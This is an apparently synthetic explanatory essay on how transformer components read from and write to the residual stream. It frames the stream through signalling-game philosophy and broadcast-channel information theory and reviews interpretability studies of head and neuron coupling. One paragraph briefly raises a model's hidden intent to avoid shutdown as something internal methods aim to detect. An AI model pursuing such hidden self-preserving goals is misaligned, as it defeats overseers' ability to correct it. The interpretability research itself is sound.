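# The Transformer Residual Stream as a Broadcast Channel: What a Signal with Many Readers Says

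## The residual stream, signalling games and the question of content

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current language models, including those that run ChatGPT and Claude. It takes a stretch of text and scores every possible next word or word fragment. To do this, the network represents the text as vectors (lists of numbers), and its layers add further vectors to them. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Every later part of the network can use what an earlier part adds to the stream, and several may do so in different ways.

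Philosophers and game theorists have long asked what gives a signal its content, mostly with animal calls and human conventions in mind. The question is awkward for the residual stream because many parts of a transformer, with little in common, can use the same vector. To state the question properly, we need some background on how these parts read from and write to the stream, and on the simplest mathematical model of signalling, which the philosopher David Lewis published in 1969.

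### How components read and write

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A learned table, the embedding, supplies a vector for each token, and the residual stream at that token's position starts out as this vector. The layers come next. Each has two halves: a set of attention heads that run side by side, then a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Each half takes the stream as input, computes an output of the same length and adds it back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

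$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\big)$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding, $h_{k-1}$ is the stream entering layer $k$, and $h'_k$ is the stream after that layer's heads have added their outputs but before its MLP has. So the stream at any depth is the embedding plus the sum of all earlier head and MLP outputs.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described the stream as a "communication channel" in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, because it does no processing itself and all the layers communicate through it. They traced its additive design to older architectures such as highway networks. They used this design to analyse models with at most two layers and no MLPs, following what each component adds to the sum and which later components read it. The arithmetic holds at any depth, though,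 and *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a general proposition that components of standard transformers have no other channel across layers and positions. Knowing that the channel exists is not enough to know what passes along it. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) provided the first map of the connections among all the components of a full transformer, nearly five years after the Anthropic paper.

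Attention heads move information from one position to another. Take a head at work on position $i$. It multiplies the stream's vector there by a query matrix, $W_Q$, which yields a short vector, the query. It multiplies the vector at each position $j$ up to and including $i$ by a key matrix, $W_K$, which yields a key for each. The dot product of the query with a key measures how well the two match, and a softmax function (it turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one) converts the scaled matches into attention weights $A_{ij}$. A third matrix, $W_V$, makes a value vector out of each position's stream. The head averages the values according to the weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix, $W_O$, and adds the product to the stream at position $i$:

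$$\text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V h_j$$

Queries, keys and values are often only 64 or 128 numbers long, while the stream's vectors range from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. In the typical toy model that Elhage and colleagues studied, twelve heads of 64 dimensions worked on a stream of 768. Each of a head's three reading matrices could therefore respond to at most 64 of the stream's dimensions and was unaffected by differences in the rest.

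A vector in the stream can thus affect attention in three ways. It affects which positions a head draws on through the query, how strongly later positions draw on this one through the key, and part of what the head copies through the value. Elhage and colleagues found a pair of heads that shows how the key works. Suppose that a text mentions "Mary Quill" and later reaches "Mary" again. An early head has already written, at the position of "Quill", a vector that identifies the token before it. A later head, which they named an induction head, uses this information about the earlier token to find where to attend. It reads the vector through its key matrix, matches it with the second "Mary", and so attends to "Quill" and raises the score of "Quill" as the next token.

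An MLP neuron is simpler. It works at one position only, and computes

$$a = \sigma(w_{\text{in}} \cdot h + b)$$

where $h$ is the stream's vector, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which lets positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. The neuron then adds $a\,w_{\text{out}}$ to the stream. In other words it reads along one direction, $w_{\text{in}}$, and writes along another, $w_{\text{out}}$. Training fixes both, and only the strength $a$ varies with the text. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. (Many newer models, Llama 3 among them, use a gated variant in which each neuron reads along two directions and multiplies the results.)

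The unembedding matrix is also a reader of the residual stream, but its output leaves the network. After the last layer, it turns the final vector into next-token scores. Each token's score is the dot product of the final vector with that token's row of the matrix, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Because the final vector is a sum, each score is the sum of separate contributions from the embedding, every head and every neuron. The embedding contributes even if no layer uses it. In a model with no layers, this contribution could at best capture which token tends to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack".

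The equations above leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling that transformers apply to the stream's vector before each read. Elhage and colleagues showed that most of it folds into the neighbouring matrices. The remaining step divides the vector by a number that depends on the whole vector, so a given write has less effect on a reader when the rest of the stream varies widely around its average. This division changes how strongly a reader responds to a write, but not which directions it reads.

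Rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so no single coordinate of the stream has a special status. Researchers therefore look for a direction $\phi$ along which the stream's vector $h$ extends further when some feature is present, and they measure the feature's strength by the dot product $\phi \cdot h$. This number plays the part of a signal's value. The idea that concepts correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues judge it a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Linear probes and experiments that steer a model along one direction support it, but some well-documented features do not fit on a line.

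### Lewis's signalling game

Lewis wanted to show how a convention of meaning could exist without an earlier agreement in words. His best-known example is the lantern code of the American Revolution, which Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020) retell in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*. The sexton of a Boston church sees how the British army is coming and hangs one lantern if by land, two if by sea. Paul Revere sees only the lanterns and prepares the defence accordingly. Both want the same outcome. The sexton follows a sender's rule, which maps states of the world to signals, and Revere follows a receiver's rule, which maps signals to acts.

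*Marking Indicatives and Imperatives* (Chen 2025) describes the smallest version of the game, which has two states, two signals and two acts. Each state occurs with probability one half. The sender observes the state and sends a signal, and the receiver observes the signal and acts. Both players get 1 if the act matches the state (act 1 in state 1, act 2 in state 2) and 0 otherwise. The signals have no meaning at the outset, and sending one does not reduce the sender's payoff.

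Each player has four possible rules. Huttegger (2007), in *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives*, works out the average payoff, the same for both players, for all sixteen pairings:

| Sender's rule | Receiver: act 1 on signal 1, act 2 on signal 2 | Receiver: act 2 on signal 1, act 1 on signal 2 | Receiver: always act 1 | Receiver: always act 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal 1 in state 1, signal 2 in state 2 | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
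| Signal 2 in state 1, signal 1 in state 2 | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Always signal 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Always signal 2 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Two pairings give the full payoff, and Lewis called these signalling systems. One is in the top left cell. If only the receiver changes its rule, play moves along the row and the payoff drops to ½ or 0. If only the sender changes its rule, play moves down the column, with the same loss. Any change by one side makes both worse off, so the pairing is a strict Nash equilibrium. The other signalling system, with the signals swapped, is stable for the same reason and gives the same payoff, so which signal goes with which state is pure convention.

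The four cells at the bottom right are also equilibria, but weaker ones. The sender ignores the state and the receiver ignores the signal, so neither gains or loses by changing alone. Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, points out that selection therefore removes mutants that depart from a signalling system but not those that depart from mutual inattention. In the standard model of natural selection, almost every starting population evolves to a signalling system when there are two equally likely states. When one state is much more common than the other, some populations get stuck with receivers who ignore signals and always perform the act that suits the common state.

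The players in a signalling game do not need to think. Lewis assumed rational agents with beliefs about each other, but Skyrms dropped that assumption. Chen describes a learning process that involves no reasoning. The sender has an urn for each state, filled with balls marked with signals, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, filled with balls marked with acts. Both draw at random. If the act suits the state, each player adds another ball of the kind just drawn to the urn it came from. Otherwise nothing changes. Repeated draws can bring the pair to a signalling system.

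Training adjusts all of a transformer's weights together, in small steps that reduce a single measure of error, so in the game's terms a head that writes a vector and a neuron that reads it have the same payoff. The neuron has its reading direction partly because of what the head writes, and the head writes in that direction partly because the neuron uses the result. Planer and Godfrey-Smith regard this mutual shaping as the core of communication, and they name natural selection, reinforcement learning, imitation and rational choice as processes that can produce it. They don't list gradient descent, the usual training method, but it is similar in that it keeps the pairings of rules that work.

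They also caution that being downstream of a supposed signal is not enough to make something a receiver, and that signals inside an organism do a good deal of computing as well as carrying messages. Both points apply to transformers. A head reads a stream that other components have already written to, rather than observing the world directly, and the "state" it responds to may be a fact about the text or only an earlier intermediate result. On their view, communication is a matter of degree, with lanterns closer to a pure case than neurons. That seems right for the residual stream too. The signalling game is a model of it, and experiments must determine how closely a given writer and reader match that model.

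### Report or order

Suppose the players have settled into the signalling system at the top left of the table. Signal 1 could mean "state 1 holds", because the sender sends it only in state 1 and always does so then. It could also mean "do act 1", because the receiver performs act 1 whenever it receives the signal and never otherwise. Nothing in the game favours either reading. Huttegger concludes that signals in so simple a game refer to pairs of a state and an act, and Franke (2012), in *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning*, says they seem to be hybrids of assertion and directive.

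A signal has indicative content to the extent that it reports how things are, and this content can be true or false. It has imperative content to the extent that it directs an act, which someone can carry out or fail to carry out. Chen illustrates the difference with "The door is closed" and "Close the door", which concern the same state of affairs and differ only in whether the speaker reports it or tells someone to bring it about. Lewis had already distinguished signals-that from signals-to, and called signals that fit both descriptions neutral. He proposed telling the two kinds apart by which player has to deliberate, and later writers have devised rival formal tests.

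The philosopher Ruth Millikan, who approaches the question from biology, begins *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995) with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A list of groceries can be a shopping list or an inventory. If it doesn't match what is in the bag, the mistake is in the bag when it is a shopping list and in the list when it is an inventory. The same written list can serve as either, so the difference has to come from how people use it. Millikan calls representations like the shopping list directive and those like the inventory descriptive, which correspond to imperative and indicative.

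Millikan's main claim is that some representations describe and direct at the same time. She named them after the pushmi-pullyu, the Doctor Dolittle animal with a head at each end. When a hen finds food and calls, her chicks come running. The call exists because it brings them to food, so it directs them to come and eat. It can do that only if there is food where the hen is, so it also describes where food is. These two contents differ, but the chicks don't have to infer what to do from a belief about food and a desire to eat, because the call directly causes them to run. Millikan therefore regards pushmi-pullyu signals as more primitive than pure reports or pure orders, since an animal must be able to combine a report with a goal, or an order with facts, before it can use either.

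The chicks all respond to the call in the same way, but the components that read a residual stream can use the same signal differently. For example, an early head might write along a certain direction whenever the text so far is in French, and two later components might read that direction. One is an MLP neuron that combines it with other clues, such as place names and spellings, to estimate whether the writer lives in Quebec. The other is the unembedding, where the same direction raises the scores of French words. The neuron uses the vector as an inventory, recording that the text is in French, which is not enough on its own to settle where the writer lives. The unembedding uses it much more like a shopping list, as an instruction to write French.

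Suppose the head mistakenly writes the vector on a passage of Catalan. As a report, the signal is false. As an order, it is neither true nor false, and the network has carried it out if the next word is in French. The vector may have a single content that both describes and directs, like the hen's call. Or it may have one content for the neuron and another for the unembedding, and no further content of its own. Millikan leaves room for the second answer, since she takes content to depend on function and allows the same representation to carry two contents. In one of her examples, a university catalogue states that professors will hold office hours every day during registration week. This informs both students and professors, but gives only the professors something to do. Lewis's game has a single receiver, so representing such a case requires one of the versions with several.

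The difference matters in practice to anyone who searches a network for goals. Barez and colleagues count intents hidden from a model's outputs among the things that researchers most need internal methods to find. A direction that tracks some outcome, such as the model avoiding a shutdown, may only describe that outcome, or it may push the network's output towards bringing it about. Showing that the direction is active whenever the outcome comes up is not enough to establish which it does.

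## What it means to call the residual stream a broadcast channel

Suppose a head writes a vector that marks a passage as French, and both a neuron and the unembedding read it. Saying that the head "broadcast" the vector can mean three things. The first is that the vector is available to every later component, which is the only one of the three that the architecture guarantees. The second is that many components respond to the vector, so their outputs would differ without it. The third is that many components' responses to it change the model's output.

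### Available, read and used

In a standard transformer, a vector that a head adds to the residual stream in layer 3 is part of the input to every later head and MLP at the same token position. This is true even if the network's weights are random.

Whether a component responds to a written vector $w$ depends on the component's weights. A neuron that reads along $w_{\text{in}}$ receives $w_{\text{in}} \cdot w$, which is zero if the two vectors are orthogonal. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) found that most dot products between neurons' input weights and the output vectors of earlier layers are close to zero. Even a large dot product shows only that a response is possible. If the vector raises a ReLU neuron's input from −5 to −4, for example, the neuron still outputs zero. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* similarly distinguishes the channels that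 a model's weights permit from the traffic on a particular text.

Use is harder to establish, because a neuron may respond strongly to a vector and still not affect the model's output if a later layer cancels what the neuron writes. To test for use, an experimenter has to change what one reader receives, leave the other readers alone, and check whether the output changes. For the French vector, that means removing it from the neuron's input while keeping it in the unembedding's input.

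Availability itself rests on plain addition, which some recent designs modify. One of them, Attention Residuals, comes from the Kimi team. As *Depth Memory* (2026) describes it, layer $l$ receives

$$a_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{l,i}\, v_i$$

where $v_0$ is the embedding, $v_i$ is the output of layer $i$, and the weights $\alpha_{l,i}$ sum to one. Each layer has its own weights, whereas the ordinary stream gives every earlier output the same weight. Two layers can therefore receive the same write at very different strengths. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes another departure, in which the model keeps several parallel streams. Each layer reads a mixture of them, and a further matrix remixes the streams from one layer to the next. In such models even availability is a matter of degree.

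### One vector and four readers

A small example shows what availability does not determine. Suppose the stream has three dimensions and starts at zero. One writer adds $(1, 0, 1)$, and four readers each take the dot product of the stream with their own direction. Then a second writer adds $(0, 0, -1)$, leaving $(1, 0, 0)$.

| Reader | Direction it reads | Value after the first write | Value after the second write |
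|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| B | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| C | (1, 0, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| D | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |

All four readers had equal access to the first vector, but A and B got 1 from it while C and D got 0. D got 0 because the writer put nothing in the dimension it reads. C got 0 because it reads the difference between the first and third coordinates, which happened to be equal. After the second write, these coordinates differ, and C gets 1. B now gets 0, just as it would if neither writer had written anything.

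In general, a reader with direction $r$ receives

$$r \cdot h = \sum_k r \cdot w_k$$

where $w_k$ is what writer $k$ added. The reader gets only the total. B has no way to separate the first writer's 1 from the second writer's −1, and A would also get 1 from $(1, 5, -3)$. So what reaches each reader is its own projection of a sum of many writers' outputs.

It also matters whether the writer is a neuron or a head. A neuron always writes along the same direction, and only the strength of the write varies. A neuron in the first writer's place would write $(a, 0, a)$, so A and B would both receive $a$, and C and D would receive zero whatever the value of $a$. Each reader gets the same number multiplied by its own constant, which is about as close as a transformer comes to sending one signal to every reader. A head can write along many directions at once. If it writes $(u, 0, v)$, and $u$ and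 $v$ vary independently, then A receives $u$, B receives $v$ and C receives $u - v$. The value A receives doesn't help predict the value B receives, although both read the same vector.

### Cover's broadcast channel

Information theory has a model of this situation. In *Broadcast Channels*, Cover (1972) considered a single source that communicates with several receivers at once, as a television transmitter or a lecturer does. With two receivers, the source has a common message $r$ for both and a private message for each, $s_1$ and $s_2$. An encoder turns these into a single input, $x$. The first receiver observes an output $y_1$, which depends on $x$ and possibly on noise, and has to recover $r$ and $s_1$ from it. The second has to recover $r$ and $s_2$ from its own output, $y_2$. Cover asked which combinations of rates, in bits per transmission, the source can achieve.

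Sometimes sending information to one receiver doesn't reduce how much the source can send to the other. Cover illustrates this with a film made for a blind person and a deaf person. His formal version has four possible inputs. One receiver can distinguish only inputs 1 and 2 from inputs 3 and 4, and the other can distinguish only 1 and 3 from 2 and 4. The source can therefore send each receiver a separate bit with every transmission. The head that writes $(u, 0, v)$ can do the same for receivers A and B if $u$ and $v$ are each 0 or 1.

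In other cases, sending more to one receiver means sending less to the other. Suppose a speaker of Spanish and Dutch has one listener who understands only Spanish and another who understands only Dutch. Each sentence is useful to only one of them. But both can hear which language the speaker is using, so the pattern of switching can carry a further message to both. In the worst case, which Cover called incompatible, whatever informs one receiver is pure noise to the other.

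When one receiver is better than the other, the source can send to both at once by adding fine detail to a coarse message, instead of taking turns between them. Both receivers recover the coarse message, but only the better one recovers the detail, which the worse one cannot distinguish from noise. As Cover (1998) describes in *Comments on Broadcast Channels*, the better receiver decodes the coarse message first, subtracts it, and then decodes what is left. In the residual stream, information that one reader uses can likewise interfere with what another reader is trying to read.

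This only partly helps answer the question of content. In Cover's model, the source starts with definite messages, and a receiver makes an error if it recovers anything else. But an attention head isn't given a message to encode. The theory gives a way to measure how much a reader could learn from a vector, but applying it requires knowing what the messages are, which is in dispute for the residual stream.

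### Where the comparison fails

Cover's channel has one sender, whereas the residual stream has many. Information theorists call a channel with many senders and one receiver a multiple-access channel. In a relay channel, an intermediate station receives a signal and sends something on. *Multiple User Information Theory* (El Gamal and Cover, 1980) reviewed all three kinds of channel in a single framework. A transformer has features of each, since its heads and neurons read from the stream and write to it.

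The residual stream's readers also come in a fixed order, whereas Cover's receivers work independently on outputs of the same transmission. A reader in layer 10 gets a sum that components in earlier layers have already changed, sometimes in response to a vector that the layer 10 reader also reads. That vector can then affect the later reader both directly and through what the earlier components wrote.

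Some of these changes remove earlier writes. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that information stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it, and that space there is scarce. Halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions, and just as many have yet to read from it. They saw hints that some components free up space, including neurons that write nearly the opposite of the direction they read, and heads that attend mainly to the current token and write the negative of what they find there. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, found neurons that reduce the directions they detect, mostly in the last few layers. If one of these neurons acts between two readers of the same direction, the later reader gets a weaker signal than the earlier one, or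 none.

A later layer can make such an opposing write without responding specifically to what the previous layer wrote. Earlier work had interpreted the partial cancellation between neighbouring layers as the later layer's rejection of a particular vector. *Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) tested that interpretation in ten models with gated MLPs. On average over directions, the next MLP wrote against a direction in its input by 15% to 46% of its size, although it amplified a fifth to a third of individual directions. Replacing the vector the previous layer had just written with one it had written at another token slightly increased the MLP's opposition.

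The cause is the activation function in these MLPs, which dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. A neuron whose gate is closed therefore still lets through a small negative multiple of what it reads. If its output direction resembles its input direction, it subtracts a little of that input from the stream. Dam and Gopalakrishnan continued training a small Qwen model while gradually removing the dip, and the cancellation disappeared, though the model's predictions got somewhat worse. So a component can respond to nearly everything in the stream, and partly cancel most of it, without using what a particular vector carries.

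Information moves between token positions only through attention heads, which read along some directions and write along others. Suppose a head reads only the first coordinate and writes its value into the second. If it attends fully to a position that holds $(1, 0, 1)$, it adds $(0, 1, 0)$ at the position it attends from. D gets 1 from this write, and A and B get nothing. The head has passed on part of the original vector in a form that suits a different reader, so this is closer to relaying than to broadcasting.

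Finally, normalisation lets a write affect readers that do not read along its direction. RMSNorm, a common version, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. With $(1, 0, 1)$ in the stream, A gets about 1.22 after normalisation. If another writer adds $(0, 3, 0)$, A gets about 0.52, even though it doesn't read the second coordinate.

Trained models use this. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small that write large vectors almost entirely into about a dozen of the stream's 768 dimensions, which the unembedding barely reads. They fixed each neuron at its average activation and measured how much the model's prediction error changed, then repeated the measurement with the normalisation scale held constant. Holding the scale constant made the effect of these neurons much smaller,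 and in some cases left little of it, but it hardly changed the effect of randomly chosen neurons. The neurons lengthen the stream's vector, so normalisation shrinks all the next-token scores together, which makes the model less confident but rarely changes its top choice. A search for readers that uses only dot products would miss this effect. Stolfo and colleagues found such neurons in other models too, including LLaMA2 7B. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reported a similar effect in Gemma 2 2B, where a direction that the unembedding barely reads had a large influence on the model's confidence, but much less when they froze the normalisation scale.

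### Private signals in a shared stream

Every later component has access to the whole stream, but a writer can still send information to only some of them. Elhage and colleagues noted that layers can send different information to different layers by storing it in different subspaces. In the example, D picks up $(0, 1, 0)$, while A, B and C receive nothing from it. This makes it a private signal in the game-theory sense, where one sender has several receivers.

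No vector can reach A alone, however. Its third coordinate must be zero to give B nothing, and its second must be zero to give D nothing. C then receives the first coordinate, the same as A. In general, a writer can reach one reader alone only if that reader's direction is not a combination of the other readers' directions. Since neurons far outnumber the stream's dimensions, the readers that follow an early write will normally span the whole space. Strict privacy is then impossible, at least before the neurons' thresholds are applied. A write can still be nearly private if its dot products with all but a few readers are small.

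Attention heads make this easier because each reads from and writes to a small subspace. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) found weak signs that the heads of one layer read from somewhat separate subspaces. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) traced a particularly narrow connection in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences in which John and Mary go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, where the next word should be "Mary". Mover heads copy a name from earlier in the text, and inhibition heads in earlier layers steer them away from "John". Merullo and colleagues split each inhibition head's weights into components that each write along one direction. One or two of these components usually accounted for most of the connection to the mover head, and deleting the strongest one generally weakened the mover head's preference for the right name by 7% to 14%.

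Merullo and colleagues then replaced an inhibition head's output with a vector along that direction and varied its length and sign. At one end of the range, the mover head avoided the first name in the sentence, and at the other end it avoided the second, regardless of what the names were. The direction thus carries a position in the sentence and no information about the names. They focused on one mover head but found that the choice of head made little difference, which suggests that several mover heads respond to the same signal.

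One component can also read a subspace only weakly while others read it strongly. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, examined the 5% of directions that the unembedding of LLaMA2 models reads most weakly, and called signals there "dark". In the 13-billion-parameter model, an early MLP writes a very large dark vector at the start-of-text token. A head's attention weights must sum to one even when no token holds information useful to it, and this vector draws the spare attention to the start-of-text token, where it does little harm.

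Removing the dark part of the stream badly damaged the model's predictions. To find out why, Cancedda swapped the dark parts of different texts, position by position. This scrambled the dark signals everywhere except at the opening marker, where they are the same for every text, and most of the damage disappeared. The dark vector at the marker has almost no direct effect on the unembedding's output, but many heads in the middle layers rely on it. In the last few layers, heads and MLPs replace it with the information needed to predict the first word.

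## How widely trained models read what a component writes

The inhibition signal that Merullo and colleagues traced in GPT-2 Small runs along a single direction to a few mover heads, while many heads in LLaMA2 rely on the dark vector at the start-of-text marker. Finding out which case is more typical requires comparing all of a model's writers with all of its readers. Richard Wang did this in 2026 for seven models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Pythia families, using only their weights.

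### The coupling coefficient

In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang describes each writer by a matrix $W$, which determines the directions it can write along and how strongly, and each reader by a matrix $R$, which does the same for reading. The coupling coefficient of the pair is

$$C = \frac{\|RW\|}{\|R\|\,\|W\|}$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The product $RW$ contains whatever the writer can get through to the reader, and dividing by the two sizes keeps $C$ between 0 and 1. Elhage and colleagues had used the same formula for pairs of heads in small models. Wang extended it to neurons, the embedding and the unembedding.

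For two neurons, $C$ is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the direction one writes and the direction the other reads. In the earlier example, the writer adds $(1, 0, 1)$ to a three-dimensional stream and reader A reads along $(1, 0, 0)$. Then $RW = 1$, $\|R\| = 1$ and $\|W\| = \sqrt{2}$, so $C \approx 0.71$ and $C^2 = 1/2$. If either vector pointed in a random direction, $C^2$ would average $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. With three dimensions that average is 1/3, so this pair is aligned more closely than chance would give on average. In GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, the average would be 1/768.

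A high $C$ means that the writer and the reader concentrate on the same few directions, but $C$ doesn't measure how much gets through. A reader that responded equally to every direction in the stream would receive everything that any writer wrote, yet its $C^2$ with each of them would be exactly $1/d$, the chance level. A signal can also get through when $C^2$ is below chance. If two heads each spread their weight evenly over 64 directions and have exactly one in common, with all the others at right angles, then $C^2$ is $1/64^2$, or 1/4,096, which is about a fifth of chance in GPT-2 Small. A signal along the shared direction would still get through in full.

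### The map of GPT-2 Small

GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which form 9,504 pairs of a writing head and a reading head in a later layer. Each pair has three scores, because the later head can read through its keys, queries or values. Wang compared each score with the scores the same two heads would get if one of them were randomly rotated in the residual stream's space. The table gives the share of pairs whose score is more than two standard deviations from the average of those random scores.

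| The later head reads through | GPT-2 Small, above chance | GPT-2 Small, below chance | Pythia-6.9B, above chance | Pythia-6.9B, below chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys | 55% | 34% | 84% | 4% |
| Queries | 61% | 27% | 50% | 10% |
| Values | 25% | 65% | 31% | 50% |

In an untrained copy of GPT-2 Small, about 2% of head pairs are above chance and about 2% are below. Training therefore turns most heads either towards or away from each other. In two Pythia models with saved checkpoints, many pairs were already above chance after a thousand training steps, while most of the below-chance pairs appeared later. Later heads are generally better placed to use earlier heads' outputs to determine where they attend, through keys and queries, than what they copy, through values. Wang found this pattern in the value scores of all seven models and leaves the reason for it open.

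Almost half of the scores in GPT-2 Small are above chance, too many for a useful map. Wang therefore kept only scores that stood out from others of the same type at the same distance in layers, with a threshold that should let in at most 5% false links. This left 1,051 of 28,512 candidate links, which join 717 pairs of heads, so the average head has a strong link with about ten of the other 143.

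Layers 0 and 1 mostly hold what Wang calls broadcasting heads, whose outputs line up with what many later heads read. The middle and later layers mostly hold receiving heads. Links exist between 6% of the possible pairs in neighbouring layers, compared with 12.5% of pairs eleven layers apart. However, the heads in layer 0 score mostly below chance with the heads in layers 1 to 7, and mostly above chance with the unembedding and the heads in the last two layers.

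The embedding is read most widely. Heads and neurons in every layer read it more than chance would predict, and among neurons this tendency grows with depth. The share of neurons that read it more than chance exceeds the share that read it less by 8 percentage points in layer 0 and by 88 in layer 11. The output of a typical neuron is read least widely. GPT-2 Small has about 623 million pairs of an earlier and a later neuron, and the cosine between the earlier neuron's writing direction and the later one's reading direction reaches 0.5 in 2,066 of them, or about one in 300,000. Chance would produce none, so training made these connections. In most pairs, however, the two directions are no closer than random ones would be.

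### Removing heads and directions

Wang then tested whether the map identifies components that work together. A network clustering algorithm divided most of GPT-2 Small's heads into five communities. One community of 30 heads contained all five of the model's main induction heads, which help it copy from earlier in the text. Wang measured copying by showing the model a block of 128 random tokens twice in a row and recording how much better it predicted the second block than the first. Fixing the 30 heads at their average outputs removed 94.7% of this improvement. Doing the same to random sets of heads, matched for size and layer, typically removed 1.9%.

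The five induction heads alone accounted for 60.8%, and the other 25 heads without them for 72.9%. These shares overlap heavily, so the community includes heads that can partly take over when the induction heads fail. The result was nearly as clear in GPT-2 Medium. In GPT-Neo, however, random sets matched by layer did about as much damage as the community, and in Pythia-2.8B the community contained 443 of the model's 1,024 heads. The test supports the map best in the two smaller GPT-2 models. Because the test treats the community as a single unit, it can't show which links inside the community carry signals.

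In a second experiment, Wang looked for directions that the whole model shares. He added up how strongly each direction aligns with the embedding, the unembedding and every head's matrices, and took the ten directions with the highest totals. Of these, he chose the two that carried the most information about a token's position relative to information about its identity, since copying depends on position. He then removed both directions from the stream before every layer and before the unembedding. In six models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, this eliminated 82% to 96% of the improvement from copying, whereas removing two random directions eliminated at most 3%.

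Removing the directions also worsened the models' predictions on ordinary text. The average error rose by 1.3 to 3.4 nats in the GPT-2 models and by 8.1 to 9.7 nats in the Pythia models. A rise of 8 nats means that the probability of the correct next token falls by a factor of about 3,000 on (geometric) average, so the Pythia models lost far more than the ability to copy. This would be expected if many components use these directions, but the experiment removed them for all readers at once, so damage to a few essential readers could have produced the same result. Wide sharing was also not enough to make a direction important for copying. In the smallest Pythia model, removing the two most widely shared directions, chosen without regard to position, destroyed only 46% of the improvement, compared with 96% for Wang's pair.

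### Narrow channels between particular heads

Two years earlier, Merullo and colleagues had tried the same coefficient on pairs of heads in GPT-2 Small that other researchers had found to interact. These pairs did not reliably score higher than random ones. The arithmetic above suggests that this is because a connection along one direction hardly affects a score that covers all 64 directions.

They solved this by splitting each head's matrix into single-direction parts with singular value decomposition and scoring each part separately. One part of an inhibition head in layer 8 scored five standard deviations higher with a mover head in layer 9 than the average part did. A head that detects repeated tokens used two of its parts to reach the inhibition heads. They found no such narrow channel for the link from a previous-token head to an induction head, which runs through the keys. But Wang's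 score, which doesn't split the matrices, ranked a previous-token head as the strongest writer into the keys of every induction head. The two methods therefore find different kinds of connection, and neither gives a complete list.

Later work has moved from studying the weights to studying what models do on particular texts. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) showed that attention scores in GPT-2 usually come from a few of these parts, and that the low-dimensional signals between heads affect both the attention and the model's answers in the same name-choosing task. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) introduced a method that takes a single case of a head attending from one token to another and traces the signals that caused it back to earlier heads, MLPs and token embeddings. People can often describe such a signal in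 a few words. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) uses the same decomposition to state when a head passes information between two tokens. The token the head writes to must match a query direction, and the token it reads from must match both the paired key direction and one of the head's value directions.

A narrow channel can still have many readers, because "narrow" refers to the number of dimensions a signal takes up, and any number of components can read the same dimension. Merullo and colleagues used the directions they had found to look for other heads on the same channel, and recovered almost the whole known circuit for the task from the weights.

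### How much of its width a stream uses

Private channels need room, and trained models seem to leave plenty of it. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a model with the architecture of GPT-2 Small and measured how many dimensions its stream effectively uses. His measure was the participation ratio,

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the stream's vectors along the $i$-th of a set of perpendicular directions. If the vectors vary equally along $k$ directions and not at all along the rest, the ratio is $k$. After setting aside a few coordinates with extremely high variance, Oskin obtained 170 to 195 in the middle layers, out of 768.

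The layers also use mostly the same dimensions. Pooling layers 8 to 11 gave a ratio of 183, compared with about 175 for the highest single layer in that range. If each layer used a separate subspace, the pooled ratio would have been about 600 or more. A vector written in the shared quarter of the stream is therefore where most other components read and write.

To show that the rest of the residual stream was available, Oskin added a head in layer 8 that wrote a randomly chosen direction wherever the word "did" occurred, and a neuron in layer 10 that read this direction and promoted the word "good". At those positions "good" rose from 920th to 3rd place among the model's predictions, while elsewhere it fell slightly, from 1,751st to 1,816th. The signal was not strictly private, since by Oskin's estimate a random direction has about half its length inside the space that the model uses.

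Larger models do not seem to use more dimensions. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) separated the directions most closely tied to the next-token prediction from the rest and measured the participation ratio of the rest. The ratio was between 33 and 65 on one set of prompts and did not grow with the width of the stream. It depends strongly on the prompts, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Oskin's.

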